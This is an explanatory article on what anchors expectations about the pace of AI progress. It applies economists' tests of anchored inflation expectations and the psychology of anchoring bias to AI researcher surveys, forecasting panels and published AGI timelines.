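# What Anchors Public and Expert Expectations About the Pace of AI Progress

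## What does it mean for expectations about AI progress to be anchored?

Expectations about AI progress are beliefs about how fast artificial intelligence will improve and when it will reach some stated level of ability. AI researchers, investors, government ministers and parents wondering what their children should study all hold them. These expectations differ by decades between people and can shift a long way in a short time. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of how people forecast AI.

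An economist who saw a long-run inflation forecast jump like that would call it unanchored and worry. It is much less clear that anyone should worry when an AI forecast does the same, partly because "anchored" has two established meanings. Economists regard anchored expectations as an achievement, while psychologists regard an anchored estimate as a mistake.

### The economists' meaning

Bernanke (2007), in *Inflation Expectations and Inflation Forecasting*, a speech given as chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), used "anchored" to mean "relatively insensitive to incoming data". If prices rise faster than expected for a few months, people's expectations are well anchored if they leave their long-run forecast about where it was, and poorly anchored if they raise it considerably. Central bankers care because people set wages and prices partly by the inflation they expect. A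 jump in oil prices raises other prices only once if long-run expectations stay steady, but if they rise, workers ask for higher pay, firms raise prices to cover it, and inflation persists.

Bernanke pictured the public as learners who do not know the long-run rate of inflation and have to estimate it from what they see. A simple version of such a learning rule is:

new long-run estimate = old estimate + *k* × (observed inflation − expected inflation)

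The bracket is the news surprise, the part of the figure that people had not expected. *k*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the surprise that passes into the long-run belief, and it is close to zero when expectations are anchored. A small *k* makes sense when people have good reason to be confident about where inflation is heading. A central bank can give them that reason by naming a target (2 percent a year in the Fed's case, since January 2012) and raising interest rates when inflation runs above it. One bad month is then weak evidence about inflation ten years out.

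The inflation surge that began in 2021 was a hard test of whether expectations were anchored. The Cleveland Fed's *The Anchoring of US Inflation Expectations Since 2012* found that professional forecasters' predictions for the next five years drifted away from 2 percent until early 2023, while their predictions for years six to ten hardly moved. They seem to have expected the surge to pass. The same commentary notes that economists have no agreed definition of anchoring, but do agree that when expectations are anchored, long-run forecasts are close to the target, revisions are small, and forecasters disagree little. Agreement alone doesn't show anchoring, since forecasters could all settle on the same wrong number.

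Most formal tests measure how far the average or median forecast moves on news, which can hide differences between forecasters. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Binder, Janson and Verbrugge (2019) examined 35 professional forecasters individually. The median long-run inflation forecast had been near 2 percent for years, but none of the 35 stayed close to the Fed's target throughout 2012–2018. Some forecasts fluctuated, while others were stable but away from the target. All the forecasters presumably knew the target, so Binder and colleagues attributed the gaps to doubt about whether the Fed would, or could, meet it. The Fed's announcement of the target in 2012 changed little at first. Forecasters moved towards the target mostly after December 2015, when the Fed raised interest rates.

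### The psychologists' meaning

In psychology, an anchor is a starting number, which may have nothing to do with the question. In a classic demonstration published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* recounts that the group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent, while the group that got 65 gave 45 percent. The participants had watched the wheel spin, so they had good reason to ignore the number. Paying them for accuracy did not shrink the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are given and stop adjusting too soon.

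*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, replicated the result with anchors of 12 and 65, this time asking for the number of African countries. The mean estimates were 26 and 48, respectively. The effect was larger for a question about the height of the world's tallest redwood. People who first saw 85 feet guessed 165 on average, and people who first saw 1,000 feet guessed 839.

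People also anchor on partial results from their own calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. The correct product is 40,320. This kind of anchoring may matter more for AI than the kind in the wheel experiment, because many measures of AI ability grow by repeated doubling, and someone who works out the first few doublings and guesses the rest will probably underestimate the total by a lot.

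Economists' term "anchored expectations" means something different from psychologists' term "anchoring effect," but the anchoring effect can make expectations look anchored. For example, a person who starts from last year's forecast and adjusts it too little will seem to have steady expectations.

### Who forecasts AI, and what they forecast

AI researchers answer large surveys every year or so. Platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from anyone who signs up and score them afterwards. Investors reveal their expectations in the prices they pay, company leaders state theirs in interviews, and officials write theirs into strategies and budgets. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes a repeated survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions experts,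 superforecasters and the public side by side. LEAP's experts include many people who do not build AI. Of the 277 in *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at think tanks.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks it 50 percent likely. The median can differ from the single most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, and later had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

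The stated level of capability matters at least as much. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but definitions differ. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel said 2050 and superforecasters said 2047. Part of that gap is real disagreement, and part may come from different definitions. LEAP's demanding definition requires a commercial system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. And the survey asked when most of the panel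 would *agree* that such a system exists.

The 2050 figure is the middle year if the panel reaches that agreement before 2100, which the median expert thought was 80 percent likely. Without that condition, the year by which the experts would give even odds of agreement falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The researcher surveys use a different milestone, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2060 and 2047 figures refer to HLMI.

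Other forecasts concern a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare models over time and check predictions fairly soon. Forecasters closely watch one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In spring 2026 LEAP asked when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

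### No one sets a target for AI

A steady inflation forecast is sensible because a central bank has a target and the means to bring inflation back to it. No institution has set a target rate for AI progress and committed to returning to it. Companies and governments can still speed up or slow down research, and forecasters take this into account, often by stating that their dates assume no deliberate slowdown.

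The economists' verdict therefore doesn't carry over to AI timelines. When a long-run inflation forecast doesn't change after a surprise, the likely reason is trust in the central bank. When an AI timeline doesn't change, the forecaster may have judged the news unimportant or may not have reconsidered the forecast. A change in a timeline is just as hard to interpret. In the learning rule, *k* should be small only where a surprise carries little information about the long run, and there is no agreement on how much surprises about AI carry.

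Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an example of the habit going wrong. AI progress had sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 Todd, who writes about AI, could not tell whether the faster trend would last or fall back to the old one, so many of Todd's forecasts fell between the two. A credible central bank teaches people to expect inflation to return to normal after a spike, but nothing was pulling AI progress back to its earlier pace, and the faster trend continued. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

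So two separate questions apply to any belief about AI: whether it moves, and whether the evidence supports what it does.

| | The evidence supports it | The evidence does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The belief stays put** | August 2026: the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adds two new methods and its dates barely change | Mid-2025 to spring 2026: the public hardly changes its view of AI's eventual impact while AI beats most forecasts |
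| **The belief moves** | November 2026: the same group moves its dates to 2027 after a result its model had thought very unlikely | Researchers with the same evidence give different dates when a survey rewords the question |

The AI Futures Project appears twice, which shows that the same forecaster can be steady at one time and not at another. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began using two new kinds of evidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat more confident.

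METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had put even odds on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team and no AI. By the update, the whole group thought such a system likely in 2027. A surprise that large, on a quantity so central to the forecast, is a good reason to revise it. How far to revise it is more debatable, because METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3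 to 3 times the historical rate.

It is harder to prove that steady expectations are unjustified. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and again in 2026 to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The public's mean answer rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Todd counts the public among the groups that most underestimated recent progress, so inertia is a reasonable guess for why its answer changed less, but nobody can check a belief about 2040 yet.

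Researchers' forecasts about mathematics are easier to check. In December 2024, their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar award each, was about 2054. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". A miss of about 28 years suggests that few of the researchers had a firm basis for the date, though it does not prove that they reasoned badly.

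### What could serve as an anchor instead

Even without a target, evidence, authorities, or the question a forecaster is answering could hold expectations about AI in place.

The obvious evidence for anchoring expectations is a trend line. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called METR's time-horizon trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, though they granted that it has flaws. Unlike an inflation target, a trend line fixes a speed, which is itself an estimate. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and partly for that reason moved the forecast date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone who follows a trend faithfully will therefore revise their forecasts often.

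Company leaders and governments come closest to the central bank's role, because they know things that outsiders don't and have some control over the pace. Forecasters do rely on them. When LEAP asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to, some of those who gave high probabilities cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind, while one who gave a low probability cited the president of the Clay Institute, which offers the prizes. But this influence is limited, since LEAP's experts as a group expected far less than the heads of AI companies had warned of. Company leaders also have products to sell and money to raise, so listeners have reason to discount their predictions. Todd's scorecard suggests that listeners have lately discounted them too much, since the leaders' predictions were slightly too fast and almost everyone else's were too slow.

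A survey question can also be an anchor. It has to name a milestone, and often a year or a probability, and respondents may start from those as Tversky and Kahneman's participants started from the number on the wheel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. They are likely to be strongest in people who have never thought about a date before and have little besides the question's wording to start from.

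## How can one measure whether expectations are anchored?

One can plot long-run forecasts over time, but a flat line is only weak evidence that expectations are anchored. US long-run inflation forecasts have stayed fairly level since the late 1990s, but *Are long-run inflation expectations well anchored?* (Barlevy, Fisher and Tysinger, 2021) explains that even very sensitive forecasts will barely move if the news suggests only minor changes in inflation. A line can also be flat because people haven't updated their forecasts. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) found that professional forecasters revise their inflation forecasts infrequently and by large amounts, as people would if every revision took some fixed effort.

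Economists test whether expectations are anchored by measuring how far long-run beliefs move when news arrives. Separate tests of rationality measure whether beliefs moved by a sensible amount. AI progress has no target that determines this amount, so a test of anchoring alone can't establish whether a change in belief was a mistake.

### Responses to news surprises

The most direct test follows Bernanke's definition of anchoring, and estimates the *k* of the learning rule:

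change in far-ahead expectation = *a* + *b* × (published figure − figure forecasters expected) + error

A researcher collects forecasts of a figure such as next week's inflation, subtracts the median forecast from the published figure, and records how far long-run expectations moved on the day of the release. After many releases, the researcher fits a line to these pairs of numbers, and its slope is *b*.

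Surveys are too infrequent to show how expectations respond to economic news, so researchers use bond prices. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-indexed government bonds is the compensation investors want for inflation, and comparing bonds of different maturities isolates the compensation for a period around ten years ahead. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, tested how this far-ahead compensation responded to economic news in the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden. It responded significantly in the US, which had no official inflation target at the time, and little in Sweden, which had one. In the UK it responded significantly until the Bank of England became independent in 1997, and hardly at all afterwards. The UK had announced a target in 1992, so the announcement alone doesn't seem to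 have been enough to anchor expectations. One weakness of the method is that investors also want to be paid for the *risk* of inflation, and this payment can change while their forecasts stay the same.

For AI, the far-ahead expectation might be a forecaster's AGI date, and the surprise might be a new model's benchmark score minus the score people had predicted. Todd's FrontierMath forecast is useful for this test because it was written down before the result came in. Most model releases have no such forecast. Bond yields around release dates are a possible substitute, but the researcher has to guess how much of the news investors already expected.

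The bigger difficulty is knowing what *b* should be. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will reach some milestone after METR's time horizon has doubled ten more times, and that each doubling takes 5.5 months. The milestone is 55 months away. Then a new model has twice the expected time horizon. If the forecaster treats this as a one-off jump, one doubling is done and the date moves 5.5 months closer. If the forecaster instead concludes that doublings now take 4 months, the ten doublings take 40 months and the date moves 15 months closer. Both responses are reasonable, and a single result is rarely enough to show which one is right.

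### Short-run and long-run forecasts moving together

Barlevy and colleagues used a test that needs no data on news. Whatever made a person change their forecast for the coming year, the test measures how much of the change they passed on to their ten-year forecast:

change in ten-year forecast = *a* + *b* × change in one-year forecast + error

The ten-year forecast is an average that includes the coming year, so *b* is above zero even for a perfectly anchored forecaster. Suppose a forecaster expects inflation to be 1 percentage point higher this year, and thinks that a fraction ρ of any excess survives into each following year. The ten-year average then rises by

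(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ⁹) / 10

The slope ranges from 0.1, when none of the extra inflation lasts into the next year (ρ = 0) and expectations are completely anchored, to 1, when all of it lasts (ρ = 1) and they are completely unanchored. A slope of 0.4 corresponds to ρ = 0.77, so about a quarter of the extra inflation remains after five years.

Barlevy and colleagues estimated slopes of at most 0.4 for individual professional forecasters and households in the US, and cited an estimate of 0.7 for US firms between late 2018 and late 2020. The slope also changed quickly. In 2008 professional forecasters cut their one-year forecast by a full percentage point and left their ten-year forecast alone, but from 2009 the two moved together. This change was hard to see in the level of the long-run forecast because the short-run changes after 2009 were small.

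Averages can also hide how individual forecasts respond to current inflation. Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2023), in *Long-run inflation expectations*, modelled each professional forecaster separately and found that long-run forecasts responded to current inflation, with a median elasticity under 10 percent. When they replaced each forecaster's predictions with the average forecast, the response almost disappeared.

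With AI dates, a high slope isn't a warning sign, because a forecaster who extrapolates a trend consistently has to produce one. Suppose the forecaster from before also dates a nearer milestone, only five doublings away. A one-off jump brings both dates 5.5 months closer, so the slope of the far date on the near date is 1. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months brings the near date 7.5 months closer and the far date 15 months closer, so the slope is 2. Either slope would alarm a central banker if it appeared in inflation expectations.

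A slope near zero would mean that the forecaster doesn't see the near milestone as a step toward the far one. Someone might expect AI to master long software tasks soon and still think AGI needs a separate breakthrough. So for AI, this test mostly measures how forecasters think abilities are connected, and shows little about their trust in an institution.

### Distance from a target, and disagreement

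The Cleveland Fed measures anchoring by how far individual forecasts lie from the target. With squared distances, the average splits exactly into two parts:

average of (forecast − target)² = (average forecast − target)² + average of (forecast − average forecast)²

One measure of anchoring combines the gap between the consensus forecast and the target with the disagreement among forecasters. Neither a small gap nor low disagreement is enough on its own to show anchoring. If the target is 2 percent and three forecasters predict 1, 2 and 3 percent, their average matches the target, but they disagree a lot.

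For forecasts of the next five years, the measure rose from around 0.5 to slightly over 2 during 2022 and fell to just above 0.25 in early 2023. Before the pandemic, the measure had mostly followed disagreement, but in 2021 and 2022 most of the rise came from the gap between the consensus and the target.

AI progress has no target, so only the disagreement term is left. An extrapolated trend could replace the target, but the measure would then mostly reflect who agrees with the person who drew the trend line. Disagreement is also awkward to calculate because some people answer "never", which cannot be averaged with a year. Comparing the 25th and 75th percentile answers avoids this problem as long as fewer than a quarter of people answer "never".

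Kumar, Afrouzi and colleagues (2015), in *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations*, used a broader set of criteria. They surveyed managers of New Zealand firms, 3,153 in the first round, after the country's central bank had been targeting inflation for 25 years. Four of their five criteria don't refer to a target, so researchers could apply them to AI with some changes.

| If expectations are anchored | New Zealand managers | For forecasts of AI |
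|---|---|---|
| The average forecast is close to the target | Well above the target, for the next year and for 5–10 years ahead | No equivalent |
| People agree | For 5–10 years ahead, about 20% said 2 percent (the target), 20% said 5 percent, and 20% said between 5 and 10 | Measurable as the spread of dates |
| Each person is confident | The average manager's probabilities had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points | Measurable if people give a range of dates or probabilities |
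| Revisions are small | Managers often changed one-year forecasts by 5 points or more | Measurable if the same people answer twice, after allowing for the passage of time |
| Long-run forecasts don't follow short-run ones | A slope of 0.70, against an expected 0.1 to 0.2 | Measurable, but a slope of 1 or 2 can be reasonable |

The managers' expectations met none of the criteria for anchoring, and distrust of the central bank doesn't seem to be the main reason. Only 30 percent could pick its governor's name from four options, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Very few knew that the bank had an inflation target, and in an earlier experiment managers who learned of the target tended to move their forecasts towards it. Large and scattered revisions can therefore come from people who haven't heard the relevant information, which may also be true of the public's views on AI.

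### Forecast errors and revisions

A different approach waits for the outcome and checks whether the forecast had moved far enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, estimated

outcome − average forecast = *c* + β × (average forecast now − average forecast of the same thing last quarter) + error

If every forecaster had used all the available information, their revisions would not predict their errors, and β would be zero. A positive β means that the outcome tends to exceed the revised forecast after an upward revision, so the average forecast under-reacted, while a negative β means that it over-reacted.

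For US inflation from 1969 to 2010, β was 1.23 (standard error 0.50), meaning that when professional forecasters raised their average forecast by 1 point, inflation tended to come in 1.23 points above the new forecast.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko turned this into a speed of learning. Suppose that each quarter a share λ of forecasters take in no new information, while the rest switch to the best possible forecast. The new average is then

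average forecast now = (1 − λ) × best forecast + λ × last quarter's average

The best forecast minus the new average equals λ/(1 − λ) times the revision, so β = λ/(1 − λ). With β = 1.23, λ is 0.55, and the average forecaster updates every six to seven months.

In this model, each forecaster does the best they can with what they know, and the group under-reacts because some members are behind on the news. Testing whether individuals reason badly requires running the regression on each person's own errors and revisions. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, did so for 22 forecast series, covering variables such as GDP, unemployment and interest rates. The group averages mostly under-reacted, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found, but the typical individual over-reacted.

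These findings can both be true, although they look contradictory. Suppose some news justifies raising a forecast by 1 point, but only four out of ten forecasters notice it, and they raise theirs by 1.5 points. The average rises by only 0.6 points, which is too little, even though each forecaster who reacted did so too strongly. In the model that Bordalo and colleagues fitted, forecasters respond to their own information about 50 percent more strongly than they should, and not at all to information that only others have.

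The sign therefore means something different for a survey median than for a named forecaster. If a survey's median AGI date lags behind events, that doesn't show that any particular respondent is stubborn.

A positive β has other possible causes. A forecaster who sells a consistent story to clients may change it slowly on purpose, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko showed that this produces the same equation. β can also change over time. They found that forecasters updated faster during recessions, and with little lag after the widely known attacks of September 11, 2001. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* finds that they do not, and attributes this to unforeseeable changes in the economy.

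How people react to news also depends on its strength. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, both in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. If that holds for AI, people may over-react to routine model releases and under-react to the occasional real jump. A single β would combine the two errors and might come out near zero.

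Researchers can use Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test to check whether forecasters have revised their forecasts of benchmark scores enough, because those forecasts resolve within a year or two. They can't run it on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because there is no outcome to compare them with. Even benchmarks provide less data than their number suggests. If AI progress speeds up, scores on twenty benchmarks will probably all beat their forecasts in the same year, so those twenty errors amount to something closer to one observation, whereas Coibion and Gorodnichenko had four decades of inflation data.

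One variant of the test doesn't need outcomes. If a forecaster has used all the available information, nobody should be able to predict their next revision from their last one. Several revisions in a row in the same direction suggest that each was too small. But even a forecaster who uses all the available information can push their AGI date later year after year, because each year without AGI rules out some early dates.

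### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test of beliefs about a yes-or-no event that uses only the probabilities a person states over time, so a researcher doesn't need to know what the news was or what it meant. The idea is that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

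They defined two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in the probability

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half, and zero when the person is sure either way. For a Bayesian, someone who updates probabilities correctly on evidence, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

For a Bayesian, the expected movement in beliefs equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Let *p* be today's probability and *q* tomorrow's. On average, *q* must equal *p*, since anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident now. Expected movement is the average of (*q* − *p*)², which therefore equals the average of *q*² minus *p*². Uncertainty is *p* − *p*² today and *q* − *q*² tomorrow. Because *p* and the average *q* cancel, the expected fall in uncertainty is also the average of *q*² minus *p*².

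Once the event is settled, no uncertainty remains, so expected movement over the whole history equals the starting value of *p*(1 − *p*). Augenblick and Rabin illustrated this with the chance of two heads in two coin tosses, which starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50 percent and then goes to either 0 or 100 percent, for a total movement of 5/16 in both cases. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. The two outcomes of the first toss are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

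A forecaster's probability that AI will pass some milestone by 2030 might go 20%, 50%, 20%, 50%, 20%. Movement so far is the sum of the squared changes, 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. A Bayesian should expect total movement by resolution to equal the initial uncertainty, which here is only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

A movement of 0.36 is far too little evidence to conclude that the forecaster isn't Bayesian, because 0.16 is an average and some Bayesian histories will exceed it. Since movement can't be negative, a Bayesian can have a movement of 0.36 or more at most 0.16/0.36 = 44 percent of the time. For this formula to give a limit of 5 percent, movement would have to reach 3.2, or 36 swings of 30 points. Augenblick and Rabin also derived a tighter limit, which reaches 5 percent after 25 swings.

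The test becomes useful when it pools many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, passed the test, with movement close to the fall in uncertainty after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

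Noise is a serious problem when people state probabilities repeatedly. If each stated probability includes a random error with variance σ², every update adds 2σ² of movement on average. Errors of 5 percentage points add 0.005 per update, or 0.5 over 100 updates, which is twice the largest uncertainty any yes-or-no question can have. So a forecaster who updates a probability every week may look erratic when they are just imprecise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to language models, corrects for this noise. Augenblick and Rabin, though, had some sympathy for counting very large random errors as a fault, because a Bayesian would not make them.

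The test also requires forecasts stated as probabilities. Most AI timelines are given as a year, and a Bayesian's forecast year can move by any amount. A median that swings between 2030 and 2060 may be consistent with Bayesian updating if the forecaster thinks AGI could plausibly take anywhere from two years to two centuries. Augenblick and Rabin proved the general result for expected values, showing that no series of forecasts can be judged too volatile without knowing how spread out the possible outcomes are. The test therefore works for surveys that ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed year, but not for those that ask only for a date.

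Too little movement is even harder to detect. Someone who is certain that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year puts the probability that it arrives within the next five years at 41 percent. If it doesn't arrive, the probability for that five-year period falls each year, to 34, 27, 19, 10 and finally 0 percent. Total movement is 0.03, against an initial uncertainty of 0.24, even though this person updated as a perfect Bayesian. Had AGI arrived in the first year, the jump from 41 to 100 percent would have made the movement 0.35.

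### Why dates slip when nothing happens

The same person's median date moves as well. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, and the median is where this reaches one half:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

If a forecaster gives AGI a constant 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date stays 6.6 years away for as long as AGI hasn't arrived. Someone who says mid-2033 at the start of 2027 should say mid-2034 at the start of 2028, even without learning anything new. Anyone who measures revisions has to subtract this *no-news drift* first. A forecaster who still says mid-2033 in 2028 has in effect shortened their timeline by a year.

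A forecast date can slip by more than a year per year. In practice nobody knows the yearly chance of the forecast event, so each year without it is evidence that the chance is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is either 20 percent or 5 percent a year, with even odds on each. The median forecast is then 6.0 years away. After five years without the event, the forecaster gives the 20 percent figure a probability of only 30 percent, and the median is 8.5 years away. The forecast date has slipped by 7.5 years in five years.

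The yearly chance of reaching the milestone may also rise over time, as it would if AI were visibly approaching it. If the chance is 5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second, 15 percent in the third, and so on, the median starts at 4.5 years away. After a year without reaching the milestone, the median is 3.7 years away, so the median date moves later by only about two months.

If a forecaster gave probability *q* to an AI milestone arriving by now, and it hasn't arrived, then without other news their median should move to the year by which their old forecast reached a probability of (1 + *q*)/2. For example, someone who gave 20 percent to AGI by 2027 should, if 2027 ends without it, move their median to the year by which they had previously given 60 percent. Any difference between that year and their actual new median is a response to other news. Applying this rule requires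 a few points from the forecaster's old distribution, but many published timelines give only a single year.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 to January 2025, and then 2028. If Kokotajlo had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, the median should have slipped by about two years over that period, so keeping it at 2027 would mean that Kokotajlo had seen enough progress to cancel the drift. But if Kokotajlo had thought AGI very unlikely before 2025, the drift would have been small and the steady date would need little explanation. The medians alone can't distinguish these two cases.

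Sceptics often complain that AGI, like nuclear fusion, is always twenty years away. Repeating the same forecast does not prove it is bad, since a correct forecaster facing a constant yearly chance would do the same. But the repetition becomes more suspicious with time. If the median really is *N* years away throughout, the chance that AGI has not arrived is one half after *N* years, one quarter after 2*N* years, and so on. Sixty years of "twenty years away" has a probability of 1 in 8, which is not strong evidence of a bad forecast, while thirty years of "three years away" has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

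Someone unsure of the yearly chance that an AI milestone arrives should expect a longer remaining wait as years pass without it, unless they see progress that offsets the delay. So it helps to ask what progress they saw, and it helps more to look at the probabilities they gave for fixed dates, because other people can score those.

### Changing definitions and changing respondents

All of these tests assume that the question stays the same. Inflation forecasters can rely on a price index whose definition changes rarely and in public. For AI, the milestone often changes between forecasts, even when the same person makes them. Most of the statements in Kokotajlo's series are about AGI, but the one from November 2023 is about automating 99 percent of fully remote jobs. If the second milestone is harder, part of an apparent delay comes from the change in milestone. Forecasters also have reason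 to replace a definition once AI is close to meeting it in a way that doesn't feel like AGI, and a series that keeps switching to harder definitions will keep seeming to drift later. A survey can measure this effect by asking the same people both the old and the new wording in the same survey.

A survey's median can also move because different people answer it. Suppose three experts say 2035, 2040 and 2060, so the median is 2040. If the one who said 2060 leaves and a newcomer says 2030, the median falls to 2035, though nobody has changed their mind. Barlevy and colleagues gave the same warning about inflation surveys. If more people who expect higher inflation join, the short-run and long-run averages can rise together even if each person's long-run forecast is well anchored. With around 30 professional forecasters per round, even one person can matter, and the Cleveland Fed left out one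 forecaster's answers for this reason.

Following the same individuals over time avoids mistaking a change in respondents for a change in expectations, but it reduces the sample. Barlevy and colleagues' most recent estimate for professional forecasters, from May 2021, used 25 responses. LEAP's data allow this approach because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. The median HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys invited separate samples, so some of the 13-year shift may reflect who answered.

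## How far have expert timelines moved since 2016?

Expert timelines are much shorter than they were in 2016, but they haven't shortened steadily. AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Many of the forecasters who publish dates most frequently moved theirs later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

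Median dates can move later simply because time passes without the milestone arriving, so comparing dates alone can mislead. It is easier to compare the *wait*, the number of years from the forecast to the median date. Without news, the wait stays the same for forecasters who think the milestone has a constant chance of arriving each year, and shrinks by a year every year for those who gave it no chance of arriving yet. If the wait shrinks by more than a year per year, either news has moved the forecasters or different people are answering.

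| Who forecast what | Period | Median date | Wait | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: HLMI | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 → 2060 | 45 → 38 years | No |
| AI researchers: HLMI | 2022 to 2023 | 2060 → 2047 | 38 → 24 years | No |
| Metaculus users: a general AI system | Spring 2022 to spring 2023 | 2057 → 2031 | 35 → 8 years | Only some |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: AI worth more to a company than all its programmers | Around New Year to April 2026 | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | About 4 → just over 2 years | Yes |

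### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record of expert timelines is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. According to Todd, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part in the latest survey, in December 2024. AI Impacts released those results only in 2026, although it had published the results of the larger 2023 survey within a few months.

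The HLMI dates are easiest to compare between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts asked almost identical questions both times, surveying people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but they reworded the definition of HLMI, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

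The forecast wait for HLMI fell by seven years between those two surveys, but six years had passed. (An early analysis, AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), put the second date at 2059, which makes the drop eight years.) If the researchers of 2016 saw almost no chance of HLMI before 2022, the news of those six years brought their date forward by only a year or so. If they thought HLMI equally likely to arrive in any year, their date would have moved to 2067 without any news, so the news brought it forward by seven years. The answer is probably in between. Either way, the change is modest for a period that included GPT-3, the first language model to impress many people outside the field, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

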